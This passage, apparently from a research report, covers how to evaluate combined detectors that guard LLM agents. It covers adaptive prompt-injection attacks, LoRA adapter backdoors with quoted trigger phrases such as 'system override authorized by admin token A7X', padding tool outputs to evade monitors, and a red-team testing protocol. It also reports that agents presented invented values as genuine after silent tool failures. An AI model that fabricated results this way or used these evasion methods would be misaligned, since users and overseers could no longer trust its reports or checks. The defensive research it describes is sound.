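Detecting a bad output helps only if the agent responds sensibly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,024 tasks in which a tool returned nothing usable. When the output carried an error status, the agents never presented an invented or unusable value as genuine. When the status was normal but the value was missing, damaged or out of date, they presented such a value as genuine in up to 45.3% of cases. This suggests that a detector should mark a suspicious output as an error instead of passing it on unchanged, although the study tested faulty tools, not detectors.

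Retrying after an alarm can also help. Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. A plain retry fixed 16% of them, and a retry that named the failed check fixed 45%. Giving the details of the error, often including the correct total, fixed only 36%. When the tool itself was broken, a retry usually fetched the same bad result. The agent then has to use another source or ask a person, and either delay may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the work.

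### Attackers who know the checks

Defences against hidden instructions have done poorly in tests with adaptive attackers. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Adaptive attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time, more often than ordinary attacks did with no defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues also got past published defences of this kind by using stronger adaptive attacks.

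Those results concern instructions, so they don't show how hard it is to get false data past combined checks. The studies of false data and agent monitoring described above don't show it either, because none reports results for an attacker who knew the checks and searched for a way past them. The studies that combined signals mostly did so to detect faults or simulated data theft.

Direct evidence is therefore missing for the case that matters most here. A suitable experiment would combine a content classifier, exact checks on the numbers and a comparison with an independent record, and set their combined false-alarm rate using normal tool outputs. An attacker who knew all three checks would then look for false data that changes the agent's decision without raising an alarm. The experiment would also need to vary which records the attacker can write to, because the invoice example gives opposite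 results depending on whether the attacker controls the purchase order.

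## How should a combined detector be tested?

A test of a combined detector should measure how much harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm, and how many false alarms the detector raises in normal use. Much of the advice on such tests comes from research on altered images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists mistakes that had made weak defences look strong, and most of its advice applies to other detectors too.

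### The test, step by step

Take the bill-paying agent from the previous section, protected by a content classifier, exact checks on the numbers and a comparison with the purchase order. Its testers could proceed as follows:

1. State what the attacker can change, what they know and what counts as harm. Here the attacker might be able to edit invoices but not purchase orders, and the harm might be any overpayment above 10. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system.
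2. Set one false-alarm rate for the whole system, using normal data that played no part in training. Then leave the thresholds alone, because adjusting them after seeing the attacks makes the results look better than they are.
3. Run a varied list of known attacks and record which detectors miss each one.
4. Search for attacks that evade each detector alone, then for attacks that evade all of them at once. The joint search has to run against the complete system, including any step that reformats the data before the detectors read them.
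5. Repeat the attacks with the detectors switched off. If an attack does no harm even then, its failure against the full system says nothing about the detectors.
6. Report how often the attacker does harm without an alarm, and how much harm.

The last step can reverse a ranking based on detection alone. Suppose one system raises an alarm on 90 of 100 attacks, and the 10 it misses all cause an overpayment. A second system raises an alarm on only 60, but just 5 of the 40 it misses cause an overpayment. The second system detects fewer attacks, but those it misses cause half as many overpayments. Testers should report the harm from detected attacks separately, since the response to an alarm can also cause harm, as in the drone simulations.

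Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting a case as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks search for overpayments that the detector misses, and each finds one for 30 of 100 invoices. If the two sets of invoices don't overlap, an attacker who tries both attacks succeeds on 60, but a tester who reports only the highest single result would report 30.

### Measuring the overlap

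Suppose two detectors, A and B, each miss 20 of the 100 attacks in step 3. As in the first section, we would expect about four shared misses if the detectors miss independently, and none if their blind spots are disjoint. Now suppose the testers find 15:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 75 | 5 |
| A misses | 5 | 15 |

Detector A misses 20 attacks. Detector B misses 15 of those (75%), but only 6% of the attacks that A catches. The two share a weakness, and combining them still leaves 15 attacks undetected. The testers should look for what those 15 have in common.

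A count of zero shared misses is harder to interpret because its significance depends on how many attacks each detector missed. With 20 misses each, independent detectors would share none in less than 1% of such tests, so a zero would be good evidence that the detectors complement each other on attacks of this kind. With only five misses each, independent detectors would share none 77% of the time, so a zero would be very weak evidence.

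None of these numbers predicts the joint miss rate under an attack designed against both detectors. If the 15 shared misses are harmful and the attacker can carry them out, they prove that an attack can evade both detectors. An attacker who can choose one of them every time won't be limited to a 15% success rate.

### Two detectors for tampered adapters

Lelle (2026) measured this kind of overlap in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. An adapter is a small file of changes to a language model's weights that specialises the model for a task, and people share adapters on public websites. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. From a few mislabelled examples, some also learned to call a malicious prompt harmless if it began with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard.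 Without the phrase, these adapters worked about as well as clean ones.

The behavioural detector puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter then classifies the prompts as harmless. It computes the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase and that average. The weight-based detector measures how much the adapter changes each of 196 parts of the model, and raises an alarm when the sizes of these changes vary unusually widely. It does this without running the adapter.

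Lelle tested the behavioural and weight-based detectors on 30 tampered adapters and four clean ones. The behavioural detector caught all 30 when its phrases included some that resembled the trigger. But a defender wouldn't know the trigger, so Lelle also tested it without any such phrases. One of its two statistics then missed five adapters and the other missed four. Lelle counts six missed adapters, which must include every adapter that at least one statistic missed, so both statistics missed only three. The weight-based detector caught all six.

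The weight-based detector caught all 30 tampered adapters, including those the behavioural one missed, so the behavioural one added no detections, much as stide added nothing to the Markov detector in the first section. On a larger model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the behavioural detector did better. The best weight statistic caught 9 of 19 tampered adapters without flagging a clean one, while the behavioural detector, tested with phrases that resembled the trigger, caught all six that Lelle tried it on. The best reason to run both is therefore that a defender may not know which will work on a new model.

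The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score of the four clean adapters, so none of the four set off an alarm. But a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. Each detector's expected false-alarm rate could therefore be 20%, and the pair's up to 40%. On the smaller model, the tampered adapters' weight scores started only about 1% above the highest clean score.

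Lelle varied the number of mislabelled examples, the model, the size of the adapter and the trigger, but didn't test an attacker who tries to evade the detectors. Under the study's threat model, the attacker has full control of training, and so could try to keep the weight changes within the normal range while choosing a trigger unlike the defender's phrases.

A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", shows that the latter can work. Without related phrases, the gap statistic didn't separate three tampered adapters (0.019 to 0.031) from a clean one (0.029). The average did somewhat better. Lelle gives no weight-based results for these adapters, so it is unclear whether the pair works where the behavioural detector is weakest.

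### Rare attacks

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker tampers with one tool output in 10,000, and a system detects 90% of tampered outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million outputs contain 100 tampered ones and 999,900 genuine ones, so the system raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.9%. In general,

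precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of outputs that are tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms in this example to be true. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need to run the detector on about 33,000 independent normal outputs without a false alarm.

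Adding detectors can make this worse. If the system raises an alarm when either detector fires, a second detector with the same 1% false-alarm rate adds at most 10 true alarms and, if false alarms are independent, about 9,900 false ones. Requiring both to fire would leave about 100 false alarms and, if misses are also independent, 81 true ones. But an attacker would then need to evade only one detector.

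In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that researchers rarely test under such conditions. They examined eleven evaluations of detectors that use records of agents' actions to find hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks and other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested detectors against adaptive attackers.

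Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. The table shows results for three of them. The first uses general features of behaviour, such as the number of tool calls and the length of tool outputs. The second adds how often the agent called each tool, and the third adds the order of the calls instead of these counts.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks | AUROC, all tool names hidden |
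|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 5.4% | 0.830 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.787 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 23.8% | 0.674 |

The second detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its precision also depends on the kind of normal sessions in the data. It would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Any report of precision should therefore include the attack rate and describe the normal data.

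### New tools and new benchmarks

In the last column of the table, the agent uses tools that were absent from the detector's training data, and the order of the three detectors reverses. Abbasi and colleagues gradually hid the tool names and found that the rankings switched when about half the tool calls still involved known tools. Combining behaviour with tool counts therefore improves detection when the tools are familiar but worsens it when most of them are new.

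The thresholds also failed when all tool names were hidden, with the third detector's false-alarm rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7%. Much of the problem arose because training had never included an unknown tool. When the researchers hid some names at random during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and the AUROC with all names hidden was 0.794.

Detectors did even worse when moved to another benchmark. The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks described in the previous section. All of them had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One that reads the full text had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and it scored 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained there. It had probably learned each benchmark's wording. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and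 in none of the normal ones, so a simple search for those phrases would have done just as well.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. But with an open Llama model, it flagged 17.3% of normal sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

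One experiment by Abbasi and colleagues suggests how an adaptive attacker might begin, although they did not test one. They added 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried the attack. On AgentDrift, this reduced the detection rate from 77% to 3% for the detector that uses tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the one that uses tool order. They measured only the detectors' scores, so it isn't known whether the longer attacks would still have hijacked the agent. A test therefore needs to check whether an attack still causes harm, as well as whether it raises an alarm.

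### What a failed search supports

A search that finds no joint evasion may have been too weak, as the attacks on image detectors showed. Random trials are particularly poor at ruling out rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs one time in a billion. An attacker who searches deliberately may find it much sooner.

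A failed search is more convincing if the testers have shown that the search itself works. Several checks can help:

- Double the number of steps. If the search then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early.
- Allow larger changes. Success should never fall, because the attacker can still use the smaller ones.
- Extend the attacker's reach until evasion must be possible. For the bill-paying agent, this means letting the attacker edit the purchase order as well as the invoice. A search that still fails is faulty.
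- Plant a weakness, for example by exempting one supplier from the order check, and see whether the search finds it.

A combined detector should be tested with attacks adapted to it as well as with standard attack software. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard set of attacks on an image classifier succeeded at most 52% of the time, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. Adapted attacks can also contain bugs, according to the same paper. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the testers first read each defence's paper and source code for reasons it might fail, then designed their attacks around those reasons.

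Language-model defences show a similar gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that reword the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, human testers found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

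Anyone reporting a failed search should therefore state how much effort went into it, including the methods and settings, the number of starting points, steps and queries, the computing time, and the hours of human work. They should also give the success rate at several levels of effort. If a search succeeds on 12 of 100 cases after 1,000 steps and on 21 after 2,000, the second figure is clearly not the maximum. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence shouldn't count as secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

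Even a careful test can miss an attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that researchers mostly neglected the advice of Carlini and colleagues, and that tests that followed it could still overestimate a defence. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as sufficient, and recommend publishing the code and trained models so others can try to break the defence.

### When to test again

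A test result applies only to the detectors, thresholds and data sources tested. For example, the threshold for Lelle's weight-based detector stopped working when the adapters' rank, a setting that determines their size, changed. The threshold set at rank 16 caught none of the tampered adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The detector's statistic still separated tampered from clean adapters at both ranks, so the detector needed only a new threshold for each rank.

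Adding a detector also calls for retesting the old ones. If their thresholds rise to keep the total false-alarm rate the same, an attack that one of them used to catch may go undetected.

A change in a data source can invalidate earlier test results even if the detectors and thresholds stay the same. For example, if the company moves its purchase orders to a system that lets suppliers edit them, the earlier results for the order check no longer apply.

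Testers can save every evasion they find and rerun it after each change to check whether an old weakness has returned, which takes little effort. But the saved attacks were designed for the old system, so testers also need to run a new joint search against the changed one.
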